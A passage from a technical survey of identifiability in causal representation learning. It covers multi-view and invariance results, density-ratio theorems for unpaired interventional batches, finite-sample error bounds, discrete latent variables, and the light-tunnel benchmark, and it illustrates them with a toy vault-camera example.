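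On artificial data with independent variables, the learned blocks explained almost all the variation in the shared variables and almost none in the others. On pairs of images, the team's method had higher disentanglement scores than the adaptive algorithm of Locatello and colleagues, though they were still far from 1. It scored 0.42 against 0.11 on photographs of a robot arm, and 0.30 against 0.09 on rendered teapots. The team suspects its method did better because it doesn't have to reconstruct the images.

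Another test used two pictures and a caption for the first. The two pictures shared the object's shape and the background colour, while the first picture and its caption shared the shape and the position. All three shared only the shape. One training run matched the results of earlier methods that could handle only two views at a time. But in this test, the team told the network which outputs belonged to which shared block.

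### A distortion in every view

The definition of content does not distinguish between a fact about the scene and a flaw in how people observe it. Suppose two cameras film a painting under the same reddish lamp. The lamp's colour affects both films, so it belongs to the shared block along with the paint's colour, and adding a third camera under the same lamp would not change that. The theorem guarantees only that the block is recovered as a whole, so one learned variable may be the sum of the paint's redness and the lamp's. The entropy requirement also penalises an encoder that leaves out the lamp's colour, because that discards shared information.

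To isolate the paint, the researcher needs a view that the lamp doesn't affect, such as a chemical analysis of the pigment. That analysis shares only the paint with the films. Pairs of films under different lamps would also work, because the lamp's colour would then differ within each pair and count as style.

Both remedies assume that the films contain enough information to separate the paint from the lamp, for example because a white wall is also visible. If the films show only the apparent colour, the shared variable is the apparent colour. The films do not then determine the colour of the paint, so no encoder can recover it.

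### Other kinds of sameness

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* generalizes exact equality of shared variables to any *invariance*, a property of a block of variables that stays the same across known groups of observations. The property might be the block's exact value, its probability distribution, or the way it changes from one moment to the next. An encoder recovers the block if it preserves the invariance and loses no information about the block. The paper presents 30 earlier results as special cases.

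The invariance must be informative enough that any output depending on a variable outside the block violates it. Suppose a researcher knows only that an object's size is positive in both observations. If brightness is always positive, then size plus brightness is also positive in both, so she can't rule out that sum as a measure of size.

This argument doesn't require the changes to be interventions. To show this, the team simulated three variables in a chain, $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$, and replaced $z_2$ with new values while $z_3$ continued to depend on the old ones. A real intervention on $z_2$ would have changed $z_3$ as well. The encoder, which had only unpaired samples, still recovered the two variables whose distributions had stayed the same, with $R^2$ of 0.86 for $z_1$ and 0.87 for $z_3$, compared with 0.07 for $z_2$.

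Real interventions leave fewer variables unchanged. Li and colleagues note that the invariant block consists of every variable except the target and those it affects, directly or indirectly. A real intervention on $z_2$ would therefore leave only $z_1$ in the block.

The team also applied the idea to videos of ants, which ecologists use to estimate how a chemical affects grooming. A network has to recognize grooming in each frame, and errors that differ between videos can bias the estimate. Training the network with a penalty that keeps its errors similar in size across videos reduced the average bias from 100 percent of the true effect to 20 percent, although too strong a penalty made the results worse. The experiment shows that an invariance can be useful on real data. It doesn't test whether the network recovered the right block, because nobody knows the true latent variables behind these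 videos.

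## What is lost when before and after are not matched?

Measuring which genes are active in a cell usually destroys it, so a laboratory cannot measure the same cell before and after giving it a drug. The laboratory can easily treat some cells and leave others untreated, however. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) study unpaired data of this kind in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, and consider it more realistic than paired data in fields such as biology.

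For the vault, unpaired data could come in three batches, which papers call environments: undisturbed nights, nights when someone moved the diamond, and nights when someone looped old footage. The batches show how often each kind of record occurs, but not what an intervention did on any particular night. Suppose the diamond's position averages 0 centimetres on undisturbed nights and 2 centimetres on nights when someone moved it, with the same spread. A thief may have pushed the diamond exactly 2 centimetres to the right each time, or picked it up and put it down at random around a new spot. Matched pairs would distinguish these cases, but the batches look the same in both.

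Some of this information is lost permanently. Even a researcher who recovers $W$ and $E$ perfectly from unpaired data can't say what the camera would have shown on a given night if the diamond had been elsewhere, as the vibration example in the first section showed.

Recovering the variables also becomes harder. Brehmer and colleagues' proof first sorts the pairs by which variable the intervention targeted, and an unpaired record can't be sorted this way because it has no matching record to compare it with. The theorems for unpaired data compare whole distributions instead.

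### Density ratios

Let $W$ and $N_E$ be independent standard Gaussians again, with $E := W + N_E$. When someone moves the diamond, its new position has mean 2 and variance 1. When someone loops the footage, the position it shows is a standard Gaussian, independent of $W$.

Each record $x$ comes from one combination $(w, e)$. Its density is the density of that combination times a factor $J(x)$, which accounts for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space at that point. The mixing function is the same every night, so the factor cancels when the researcher compares two batches:

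$$\frac{p_{\text{moved}}(x)}{p_{\text{undisturbed}}(x)} = \frac{\tilde p(w)\, p(e \mid w)\, J(x)}{p(w)\, p(e \mid w)\, J(x)} = \frac{\tilde p(w)}{p(w)} = \exp(2w - 2).$$

The term for the picture cancels too, because moving the diamond doesn't change how the camera works. A record with the diamond at 3 is about 55 times as common in the moved batch as in the undisturbed one, whatever the picture shows. The researcher can estimate this ratio without knowing $w$ or the mixing function, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two batches apart. The logarithm of the ratio is a rescaled copy of $W$.

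The same calculation for looped footage gives a less convenient result:

$$\frac{p_{\text{looped}}(x)}{p_{\text{undisturbed}}(x)} = \frac{\tilde p(e)}{p(e \mid w)} = \exp\!\left(\tfrac12 w^2 - we\right).$$

This ratio depends on both variables because the normal rule for the picture involves the diamond. In general, an intervention's density ratio can depend only on its target and the target's direct causes.

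*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that several identifiability theorems all depend on the logarithms of such ratios. If two models fit all the batches, the map from one model's latent variables to the other's must preserve these ratios. The theorems differ mainly in the assumptions that limit which maps can do so. The ratios also determine whether two models that agree on the observed batches will agree on a new intervention.

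### One intervention on each of two variables

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* proves that batches alone can be enough, without restricting the mixing function or the causal effects to a particular formula. Its first theorem covers two latent variables, each a single real number. Besides the usual assumptions of faithfulness and a smooth, invertible mixing function, it requires that:

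1. all densities are smooth and positive everywhere;
2. the researcher has one batch that she knows to be undisturbed, and one batch for a perfect intervention on each variable, though she need not know which batch belongs to which variable;
3. the density ratio of each intervention always rises or always falls as its target increases;
4. the interventions are not fine-tuned to the normal behaviour of the system, in a sense explained below.

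Recovery is then elementwise, and the researcher also learns the causal graph.

Suppose a rival model, in which $Z_1$ affects $Z_2$, fits all three batches. In the first case, the moved batch is an intervention on $Z_1$ in the rival model and the looped batch is an intervention on $Z_2$. The ratio for the moved batch depends only on $W$ in the true model and only on $Z_1$ in the rival, so $Z_1$ is a rescaled $W$. In the looped batch, $Z_2$ must be independent of $Z_1$. The percentile-rank argument in Brehmer and colleagues' proof then shows that $Z_2$ depends on $E$ alone.

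The rival may also have the targets swapped, with the looped batch as the intervention on the cause $Z_1$ and the moved batch as the intervention on the effect $Z_2$. Matched pairs would show this mistake directly, but with batches it has to be detected from the density ratios.

If the rival were right, the ratio for the looped batch would be a function of $Z_1$ alone. Changing an effect doesn't change its cause, so the ratio would have the same distribution on undisturbed nights as on nights with a moved diamond. In the vault, however, substituting $e = w + n_E$ turns the logarithm of the ratio into $-\tfrac12 w^2 - w\,n_E$, which averages −0.5 on undisturbed nights and −2.5 on nights with a moved diamond. The distributions differ, so the researcher can reject the rival.

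The fourth assumption, which the paper calls *genericity*, guarantees a difference of this kind. With $r$ for the ratio of the looped batch, it requires some continuous function $\varphi$ such that

$$\mathbb E_{\text{undisturbed}}\big[\varphi(r)\big] \neq \mathbb E_{\text{moved}}\big[\varphi(r)\big].$$

The calculation above used the logarithm as $\varphi$. The ratio itself would not work, because its mean is 1 in both batches.

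The condition can fail by coincidence. Suppose the diamond's position normally has mean 1, moving it changes the mean to −1, and positions in the old footage have mean 0, all with variance 1. The ratio then has the same distribution in both batches, because it treats left and right alike, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the footage's mean shifts a millimetre to either side, the coincidence disappears. The paper argues that such coincidences should not occur when nature chooses the normal rules and the interventions independently of each other. That independence seems reasonable for accidents, but less so when a thief chooses footage to match the scene.

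The third assumption is stricter than it looks, and the vault example violates it. The logarithm of the looped ratio has slope $-w$ in $e$, so it falls with $e$ when the diamond is on the right and rises when it is on the left. The paper's two-variable experiments, which use linear effects and Gaussian noise, violate the assumption in the same way. A separate theorem for linear Gaussian variables, described below, covers both cases.

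In those experiments, the team generated 50 systems in which one variable affects the other, and mixed the variables with a small neural network. They fitted four models to each system, one for each combination of right or wrong graph and right or wrong targets. In most cases the fully correct model gave the highest likelihood to new data, and only this model came close to recovering the variables. Likelihood is therefore a usable but fallible guide to the graph and the targets.

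### Two batches for each variable

For $n$ variables, there are $n! - 1$ wrong ways to assign the intervention targets, which is 5 for three variables and more than 3.6 million for ten. The team conjectures that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough with more than two variables, given a suitable condition against fine-tuning, but its general theorem requires two per variable.

The "pair" that the theorem requires for each variable is a pair of batches, and the observations in one batch need not be matched with those in the other. For example, someone loops footage from one week on some nights and footage from another week on other nights. No night in the first batch corresponds to any night in the second. The researcher has to know that both batches came from interventions on the same variable, but she doesn't have to know which variable. She might know that the variable was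 the same because a laboratory ran the same experiment at two settings.

The second batch makes the density ratio much simpler. If positions in the first footage have mean 0 and those in the second have mean 1, both with variance 1, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{second loop}}(x)}{p_{\text{first loop}}(x)} = \exp\!\left(e - \tfrac12\right).$$

Neither loop depends on the diamond, so $W$ cancels and the ratio depends only on the picture. The theorem requires the ratio for each variable to always rise or always fall, as this one does. If that condition holds, every learned variable is a rescaled copy of one true variable. The researcher doesn't need the condition against fine-tuning or an undisturbed batch, and interventions on the other variables can't confuse her, because each pair of batches isolates its own target.

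Knowing which batches belong together is a strong requirement. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when each intervention targets one variable, knowing which batches share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the names of the variables. The requirement may also be unnecessary in practice. The paper that proved the theorem reports a further experiment with three variables, nonlinear effects and only one intervention on each variable. The right targets still gave a higher likelihood than the wrong ones in most of 20 systems, but by a smaller margin than with two variables.

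### Linear mixing

Squires and colleagues assume that both the mixing function and the causal effects are linear. Their proof uses the *precision matrix* of each batch, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix. In terms of $W$ and $E$, the precision matrices for undisturbed nights, for nights with looped footage, and for nights when the diamond's variance falls to ¼ are

$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{looped}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{moved}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

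Subtracting $\Theta_0$ from $\Theta_{\text{moved}}$ leaves a single non-zero entry, 3, in the position for $W$. The difference has rank 1, meaning it involves only one direction. For looped footage the difference has rank 2, because it also involves the direct cause of the picture. The researcher sees the precision matrices of the records, not of $W$ and $E$, but linear mixing does not change these ranks. She can therefore tell that the moved batch targeted a variable without causes, and the one direction in the difference gives her the formula for $W$.

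With an undisturbed batch and one perfect intervention on each variable, the variables can be recovered except for their order and scale. Squires and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, recovery is impossible if even one intervention is missing. For example, suppose people sometimes change how widely the diamond's position $W$ varies but never touch the camera. A model that treats $W$ and the picture's error $E - W$ as independent variables then fits both batches exactly.

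### Gaussian variables with nonlinear mixing

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear effects and requires Gaussian noise, but allows any smooth, invertible mixing function. The logarithm of a density ratio between two Gaussian batches is at most quadratic in the latent variables, as $2w - 2$ and $\tfrac12 w^2 - we$ are. In a rival linear Gaussian model, the same log ratios must also be at most quadratic in that model's variables. The team proved that, if every variable is the target of some intervention, the two sets of variables must therefore be related by a linear map.

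So the nonlinear problem reduces to the linear one. With one perfect intervention on each variable, only the variables' order and scale remain undetermined, as in the linear case. The researcher does not need to know in advance which variable each intervention targets or how many latent variables there are.

Interventions therefore rule out the rotations that passive samples allow, but the assumption about the latent variables is still substantial. Gaussian variables with a flexible mixing function can fit almost any single batch, so the assumption mainly restricts how batches may differ from one another. A diamond that is usually on its pedestal and occasionally missing would not satisfy that restriction.

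### Score-based methods

The *score* of a distribution is the gradient of its log density. Subtracting one batch's score from the other's gives the gradient of the log density ratio, which is zero except in the directions of the intervention's target and its direct causes. The difference therefore has few nonzero entries when written in terms of the true variables, and usually has more when written in terms of blends of them.

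Varici, Acartürk and colleagues use scores to handle causal effects of any form when the mixing is linear. With one perfect intervention on each variable, they recover the variables up to order and scale. According to Ng and colleagues, the 2024 paper by Varici, Acartürk and colleagues also contains a result for general mixing with perfect interventions that doesn't require knowing which batches share a target.

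### Imperfect interventions

Perfect interventions are often unavailable in genetics. RNA interference, for example, commonly changes how a gene behaves without removing the influence of other genes. In the vault example, suppose someone sometimes fits a wider lens that halves distances in the picture, so that $E := \tfrac12 W + N_E$. The picture still depends on the diamond, but less strongly.

In Squires and colleagues' linear setting, with one such intervention on each variable, each learned variable may still mix the true variable with its *ancestors*, meaning its direct and indirect causes. The learned variable for the picture may be $E + W$ instead of $E$. The one for the diamond contains only $W$, because $W$ has no causes in this model. The researcher also learns which variables affect which others, but can't distinguish direct from indirect effects. For example, she couldn't tell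 that the diamond affects the guard's log only through the picture.

Buchholz and colleagues' theorem for imperfect interventions requires the intervention to change how strongly the target depends on its causes. Tilting the camera changes only the noise term's average, which they call a *pure noise* intervention. The theorem excludes such interventions because they could again cause the picture's error to be mistaken for a causal variable. Even with these interventions excluded, they recover the variables only up to a linear map, and they learn only which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly.

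Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues (2023) extend the linear result to nonlinear causal effects and polynomial mixing functions. According to Ng and colleagues, the same ambiguity remains: each learned variable may contain its ancestors, and the graph does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. Varici and colleagues are also left with this ambiguity when the mixing is linear and the causal effects take any form.

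### A known graph

*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the researcher already knows the causal graph and the target of each intervention. The mixing function can then be any smooth, invertible function, and the causal effects can take any form. The researcher also no longer needs a condition against fine-tuning, because it only served to exclude models with the wrong targets.

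An undisturbed batch and one perfect intervention on each variable determine every variable up to rescaling. With imperfect interventions, each learned variable may again be mixed with its ancestors. This result also holds for pure noise interventions, so it covers the tilted camera. The density ratio for the moved diamond gives $W$, and the researcher knows that the intervention in this batch was on the cause.

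Knowing the causal graph doesn't reduce the number of interventions needed, because elementwise recovery still fails if even one variable with a cause is never a target. Fewer interventions are enough only when the variables are independent. For ten independent variables, nine interventional batches and one undisturbed batch are enough, while an earlier theorem needed 21 batches.

Each intervention must also change the shape of the target's distribution almost everywhere. Liang and colleagues construct a counterexample with two independent variables whose densities are flat, and equal in all three batches, inside a small square. Rotating the points within a circle in that square, by an angle that shrinks to zero towards the circle's edge, leaves all three distributions unchanged but gives new coordinates that mix the two variables. A researcher could therefore misidentify the variables inside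 the circle despite having excellent evidence about the rest of the space.

The framework also covers interventions that always change several variables at once. When the picture showed the diamond's position on a flat surface, matched pairs could not exclude a model that rotated the picture's two coordinates by an angle depending on $W$. Several batches of loops can exclude that model. Suppose the footage in three batches centres on three spots that don't lie on a line. Comparing the second and third batches with the first gives two density ratios that depend only on the picture and together determine its two coordinates. In the rotated model, the ratios would also depend on the diamond, which rules that model out. Liang and colleagues' theorem then guarantees block recovery of the picture, but doesn't establish which direction is horizontal.

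Their experiments support using the graph, since models that ignored the causal effects recovered the variables less well, and the gap widened as the effects grew stronger. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) assume the same knowledge to estimate latent variables from noisy linear measurements.

### Batches that differ in unknown ways

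Real batches may differ in several variables at once, because of imperfect interventions that nobody recorded. Ng and colleagues call such batches *general environments*. Their theorem allows any smooth, invertible mixing function, but requires each latent variable to be a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A second version lets the size of the noise depend on the causes.

The method finds the direction of causation from third derivatives of the log density. Suppose a distorting lens gives $E := f(W) + N_E$ with a curved function $f$. The part of the log density that involves the picture is

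$$-\tfrac12\big(e - f(w)\big)^2 .$$

Its second derivative in $e$ is −1 everywhere, while its second derivative in $w$ varies because $f$ is curved. This difference shows that $E$ affects no other variable. The researcher can then set $E$ aside, repeat the search among the remaining variables, and work out the whole graph. If $f$ were a straight line, both second derivatives would be constant, and the researcher couldn't use them to tell the variables apart. The vault's usual equation, $E := W + N_E$, therefore fails the theorem's requirements if it is linear in every batch.

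The graph is fully recovered, but a learned variable may contain its *surrounding parents*. These are the variable's direct causes that also directly affect everything it directly affects. The picture affects nothing in the two-variable vault, so the diamond is one of its surrounding parents. $W$ is recovered up to rescaling, but the learned variable for the picture may contain some of $W$.

The price is the number of batches. For $n$ latent variables, the theorem needs at least

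$$3n + 3m + t - 2s + 1$$

of them. Here $s$ is the number of variables that affect nothing else. To find $m$ and $t$, draw a line between any two variables if one directly affects the other or if both directly affect a third, then count the lines, $m$, and the triangles, $t$. The two-variable vault needs 8 batches. Three variables, two of which affect the third, need 18. The batches must also differ in sufficiently varied ways, so repeating the same loop eight times would not help.

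Ng and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data with three variables, where it found the correct graph in both systems they tried. The revised paper no longer claims a stronger result than Jin and Syrgkanis (2023). Jin and Syrgkanis's result leaves the same ambiguity, but it requires interventions on single variables and knowledge of which batches share a target.

### The results side by side

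In the table, "order" means that nobody knows which learned variable is which. "Scale" means a linear rescaling of each variable, while "rescaling" means one that can be nonlinear. For comparison, the first row gives the theorem for matched pairs.

| Result | Data | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions needed | Ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Counterfactual pairs | General | General | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and rescaling |
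| *Nonparametric Identifiability*, two variables | Unpaired, with an undisturbed batch | General | General, no fine-tuning | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and rescaling |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability*, any number | Unpaired, in known pairs of batches | General | General | Two different perfect interventions per variable | Order and rescaling |
| Squires and colleagues | Unpaired, with an undisturbed batch | Linear | Linear | One per variable | Perfect: order and scale. Imperfect: ancestors mixed in |
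| Buchholz and colleagues | Unpaired, with an undisturbed batch | General | Linear, Gaussian | One per variable | Perfect: order and scale. Imperfect: a linear map |
| Varici and colleagues | Unpaired, with an undisturbed batch | Linear | General | One per variable | Perfect: order and scale. Imperfect: ancestors mixed in |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Unpaired | Polynomial | Nonlinear | Imperfect, on single variables | Ancestors mixed in |
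| Liang and colleagues | Unpaired, with an undisturbed batch | General | General, known graph | One per variable, known targets | Perfect: rescaling. Imperfect: ancestors mixed in |
| Ng and colleagues | Unpaired, many batches | General | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Any kind, with enough variety | Surrounding parents mixed in |

All of these results assume that the records determine the latent variables and that no hidden common cause links the noise terms. They also assume that the researcher knows each batch's distribution exactly, which no finite sample can provide.

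## Do the guarantees hold with finite data, discrete facts and real instruments?

A researcher with a thousand nights of records can only estimate the distribution, and a small error in that estimate can lead to a large error in the recovered latent variables. Suppose $W$ and $E$ are independent and slightly non-Gaussian. Independent component analysis recovers them with unlimited data, but with a thousand nights, the model rotated by 45 degrees fits almost as well and may by chance fit better. An identifiability theorem doesn't give the number of nights needed.

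### An error bound for linear models

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, proved a bound on this error for a linear model. Each record $x$ contains $p$ numbers, and the $d$ latent variables $z$ follow

$$x = Bz, \qquad z = A^{\top} z + \nu .$$

$B$ is the mixing matrix, $A$ contains the strengths of the causal effects, and the noise terms $\nu$ are independent. They need not be Gaussian. The data are unpaired, with an undisturbed batch and $K$ interventional batches. Each intervention holds one or more variables at a constant value, and nobody tells the researcher which ones. The main assumptions are:

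1. for any two variables, some batch fixes the first but not the second, and some batch fixes the second but not the first;
2. the researcher has undisturbed records under two noise conditions, and the ratio of the two noise variances differs from variable to variable;
3. the columns of $B$ are not too close to being linearly dependent.

Fixing a variable is a stronger intervention than looping footage, because the position in looped footage still varies from night to night. A frozen picture would fix $E$, so on nights with the same frozen picture, the records would vary only along the column of $B$ that corresponds to $W$.

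The same idea works when each intervention fixes several variables. Take six variables and four batches:

| Batch | Variables held constant | Variables that still vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |

The records in batch 3 vary in three directions, and so do those in batch 4. The two batches share only one direction, the column for variable 1. For every other variable, there is also a pair of batches that share only that variable's direction. The researcher can also work out the unknown targets by counting how many directions each combination of batches shares.

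With this design, ten batches are enough for 252 variables. Interventions on single variables would require 252 batches, because Squires and colleagues showed that no variable can be left out. In general, the required number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $d$, and it cannot grow more slowly even if the researcher sees all the variables and knows all the targets.

The error bound for the estimated mixing matrix $\hat B$ is

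$$\min_{D}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big\|\hat B - BD\big\|_F \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\lambda^+}{\lambda^-}\sqrt{\frac{r\,\log(pn)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1 - 1/(pn)$. Here $n$ is the total number of records, and $r$ is the largest number of variables that vary in any interventional batch. $D$ rescales the columns, since their scale remains unknown. $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the batches' covariance matrices, and $c$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B^\top B$ divided by the largest. The sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

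Ignoring the logarithm, a hundred times as many records would reduce the bound by a factor of ten. Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier error bound in causal representation learning, which Acartürk and others proved in 2024 for linear mixing and interventions on single variables. That bound shrinks with the fourth root of $n$, so a hundred times as many records would reduce it by a factor of only about three.

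The factor $1/c$ matters most for variables that are hard to tell apart. If the diamond and the picture affect the record in nearly the same way, the two columns of $B$ are almost parallel and $c$ is close to zero. The bound is then very loose, although the theorem for unlimited data still holds.

The method also recovers the causal graph exactly, with the same probability, if no causal effect is too weak. When the covariances and the mixing matrix are well behaved, the weakest effect must be at least of the order of

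$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\log(pn)}{n}} .$$

Detecting an effect half as strong therefore takes about four times as many records.

The researcher can't turn the bound into a number of nights for her vault because the constant is unknown. The model also leaves out sensor noise, which would make the records vary slightly in every direction. The proof depends on linear mixing, so it gives no bound for nonlinear mixing or for the theorems about counterfactual pairs.

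### Yes-or-no variables

Many facts are discrete. Let $W$ now indicate whether the diamond is in the vault, and $E$ whether the picture shows it there. If the mixing function is invertible and there is no sensor noise, the four combinations of $W$ and $E$ produce four kinds of record. A model can label these with two yes-or-no variables in 24 ways. The labelings form three groups of eight, and those within a group differ only in the order of the variables or in swapping yes and no. The three groups correspond to the pairs $W$ and $E$, $W$ and $M$, and $E$ and $M$, where $M$ indicates whether the picture is correct.

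There are only three candidates here, whereas continuous variables allow infinitely many. But smoothness can't narrow them down, because it restricts how a function behaves between nearby points, and discrete combinations have no points between them.

Counterfactual pairs may not be enough to choose between the models either. Suppose the picture is right except for an occasional fault, and looped footage is as likely to show an empty pedestal as a diamond. After a loop, $M$ is yes half the time, whether or not the diamond is there, so the loop counts as a perfect intervention on $M$. Adding or removing the diamond changes $W$ but not $M$, because the live picture changes with the diamond and any fault persists. A model with $W$ and $M$ and no arrow between them therefore produces the same pairs as the true model, as the rival did in the turntable example.

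This rival fails if the old footage shows a diamond nine times in ten. After a loop, $M$ is then yes 90 percent of the time when the diamond is there and 10 percent of the time when it is gone. Unequal probabilities can therefore sometimes substitute for smoothness. The proof by Brehmer and colleagues would still need a different first step, because a yes-or-no variable often keeps its old value after an intervention. Many pairs then show no change and can't be sorted by which variable was targeted.

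Discrete data cause problems even when no variables are hidden. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that methods for discrete data can't infer the direction of causation from the same restrictions as methods for continuous data, and must use others, such as limits on how complex the noise can be.

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, recover yes-or-no latent variables from passive samples alone, without pairs or interventions. What they require instead is a record made up of many separate measurements, each of which depends on only some of the latent variables. Their theorem assumes that:

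1. once the latent variables have fixed values, the measurements are independent of one another, and each follows a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian;
2. every combination of latent values occurs, and the causal graph is faithful;
3. each measurement tends to be higher when all the latent variables that affect it are "yes" than when any of them is "no";
4. there are two separate sets of measurements, each of which has a different measurement for every latent variable, and every latent variable also affects at least one of the remaining measurements;
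5. no latent variable affects all the measurements that another one affects.

Suppose the vault's record contains readings from three weight sensors, which depend only on $W$, and the brightness of three patches of the picture, which depends only on $E$. The fifth condition holds because neither variable affects all the measurements that the other affects. In a model with $W$ and $M$, the brightness of the patches depends on both variables, because $M$ alone does not determine what the picture shows. $W$ then affects all six measurements, including the three that $M$ affects, so the fifth condition excludes this model. It excludes the model with $E$ and $M$ for the same reason.

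The proof first shows that any rival model must be a relabeling of the combinations of latent values. Three binary variables have 8 combinations, which can be relabeled in 40,320 ways. The pattern of which variables affect which measurements then excludes every relabeling except those that reorder the variables or swap yes and no. The third condition rules out the swaps, so only the order remains unknown, except at parameter values that have probability zero.

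This is a stronger result than elementwise recovery of a continuous variable, whose scale stays arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cutoff on such a scale, for example between healthy and ill, has no fixed meaning. But we still can't tell from passive samples whether the diamond affects the picture or the picture affects the diamond.

The fifth condition is a serious restriction. If every number in the record depends on both $W$ and $E$, as in a thoroughly scrambled record, the two variables affect the same measurements and the theorem doesn't apply.

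When the conditions hold, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. In simulations with 13 latent variables, the true graph had 81 arrows, including those to the measurements. With 7,000 records, the estimated graph needed about one correction on average when the measurements were Gaussian, and about 14 when the measurements were themselves yes-or-no.

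### The light tunnel

Gamella and colleagues wanted to test existing methods on a physical system simple enough that a failure would be informative. In their *light tunnel*, light from a source with adjustable red, green and blue brightness passes through two rotating polarizing filters to a camera. Other sensors measure the source's electric current, the light intensity at several points and the angles of the filters. The five latent variables are the three brightness settings and the two filter angles. Software sets these values according to a structural causal model, so the team knows the true variables and graph.

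They tested three methods, each on data that met its assumptions about the latent variables and interventions. The physical mixing function was the only part they didn't control. To find out how much it mattered, they repeated each test with a noiseless simulator that computes the measurements from simple formulas.

| Method | Data | Simulated measurements | Real measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning (Buchholz and colleagues) | Unpaired batches | Recovered the variables | Failed |
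| Multi-view learning, images with current and light sensors | Two views that share the three colours | Recovered the colours as a block | Recovered the colours as a block |
| Multi-view learning, images with an angle sensor | Two views that share one filter angle | Failed | Failed |
| CITRIS | Time series with labelled interventions | Failed, mean $R^2$ of 0.12 | Failed, mean $R^2$ of 0.09 |

For CITRIS, the scores in the table measure how well each learned block predicts the variable it should represent, where 1 is perfect. Blocks were often more strongly related to a wrong variable, with $R^2$ reaching 0.62 on the real data.

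The contrastive method's failure is the easiest to diagnose. The method succeeded with the simulator but failed with the tunnel, so Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to properties of the real mixing function that violate the method's assumptions.

The multi-view results are harder to explain. The method requires the variables that affect each view to be recoverable from that view. The current and light sensors violate this requirement, because different colour settings can produce similar readings, yet the method recovered the colours. The angle sensors satisfy it, because their readings are linear functions of the angles. The angle-sensor network learned the right function, but the image network did not recover the angles.

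The images contained the information that the multi-view method missed, since a network of the same design could read the filter angles from them when the team trained it on the true values. So the failure came from how the multi-view method learned, and possibly from how the angles appear in the images. Gamella and colleagues offer the second explanation only as a guess after the fact.

The team did not find out why CITRIS failed, but they suspect that a problem in one of its interacting parts, such as the encoder, affects all the others. The original experiments also chose among training runs using a score that can be computed only when the true variables are known. The team left this score out because a researcher with a real system wouldn't have it, which made their test more realistic but also harder than the one CITRIS had passed.

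To guard against poor training, the team searched widely over training settings, reproduced the simulated experiments in the original papers and consulted the developers. They still can't rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the methods work for a practitioner than about the theorems, which don't guarantee that training will succeed. It also doesn't test the theorem for counterfactual pairs, because none of the three methods relies on such pairs.

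After discussions with Locatello and others, Gamella and colleagues corrected a statement in their paper about the multi-view method's score and clarified when the tunnel's measurements determine its inputs. In their original abstract, they described a system on which the methods "are expected to work" and reported that all of them failed to recover the variables. In the corrected abstract, they dropped the claim that the methods were expected to work and reported that the methods do not recover the variables "consistently".

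Later papers have used the tunnel for different tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts a light sensor's reading from the colour settings while the filter angles stay hidden, but it isn't designed to recover the angles. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) learns a causal graph from data that don't identify which colour each intervention changed, but the data include the brightness settings, so the method doesn't have to recover them. No later method seems to have recovered all five hidden variables.

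Another response is to settle for recovering variables as a group. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) recover a single block containing every variable that is ever intervened on. The interventions may be imperfect, hit several variables at once and have unknown targets, as long as they are varied enough as a set. No variable in the block may have a direct cause outside it. In the vault, interventions on the diamond alone would isolate $W$. Interventions on the picture alone would not meet the condition, because the diamond affects the picture, and interventions on both would put both in the block. In the team's tests on images of a simulated robot, the learned block kept much of the information about the robot's pose, even though the data violated further assumptions.

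### Checks without the true values

The light tunnel is unusual because its operators know the true causal variables. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), researchers usually choose between simple artificial data, where they can measure success precisely, and real tasks, where they can judge a method only by how useful its output is. The paper offers detailed simulations as a compromise. But the contrastive method's success on simulated measurements did not carry over to the real tunnel.

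Scoring isn't straightforward even when the true values are known. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) argues that every score builds in assumptions, such as whether the true variables are independent and how many learned variables there are. In the light tunnel, for example, the variables affect one another, so a learned block could score highly for a variable it doesn't contain.

Without the true values, a researcher can still test a model's predictions on new data. The most useful data come from a kind of intervention that she didn't use in training. For example, pairs with looped footage can reveal that the rotated Gaussian model is wrong.

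She can also change one learned variable and look at the picture the model generates. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) does this with images of a pendulum and its shadow. Moving the light source shifts the shadow but does not change the pendulum's angle, as it should. This check requires someone who already knows how the scene should respond.

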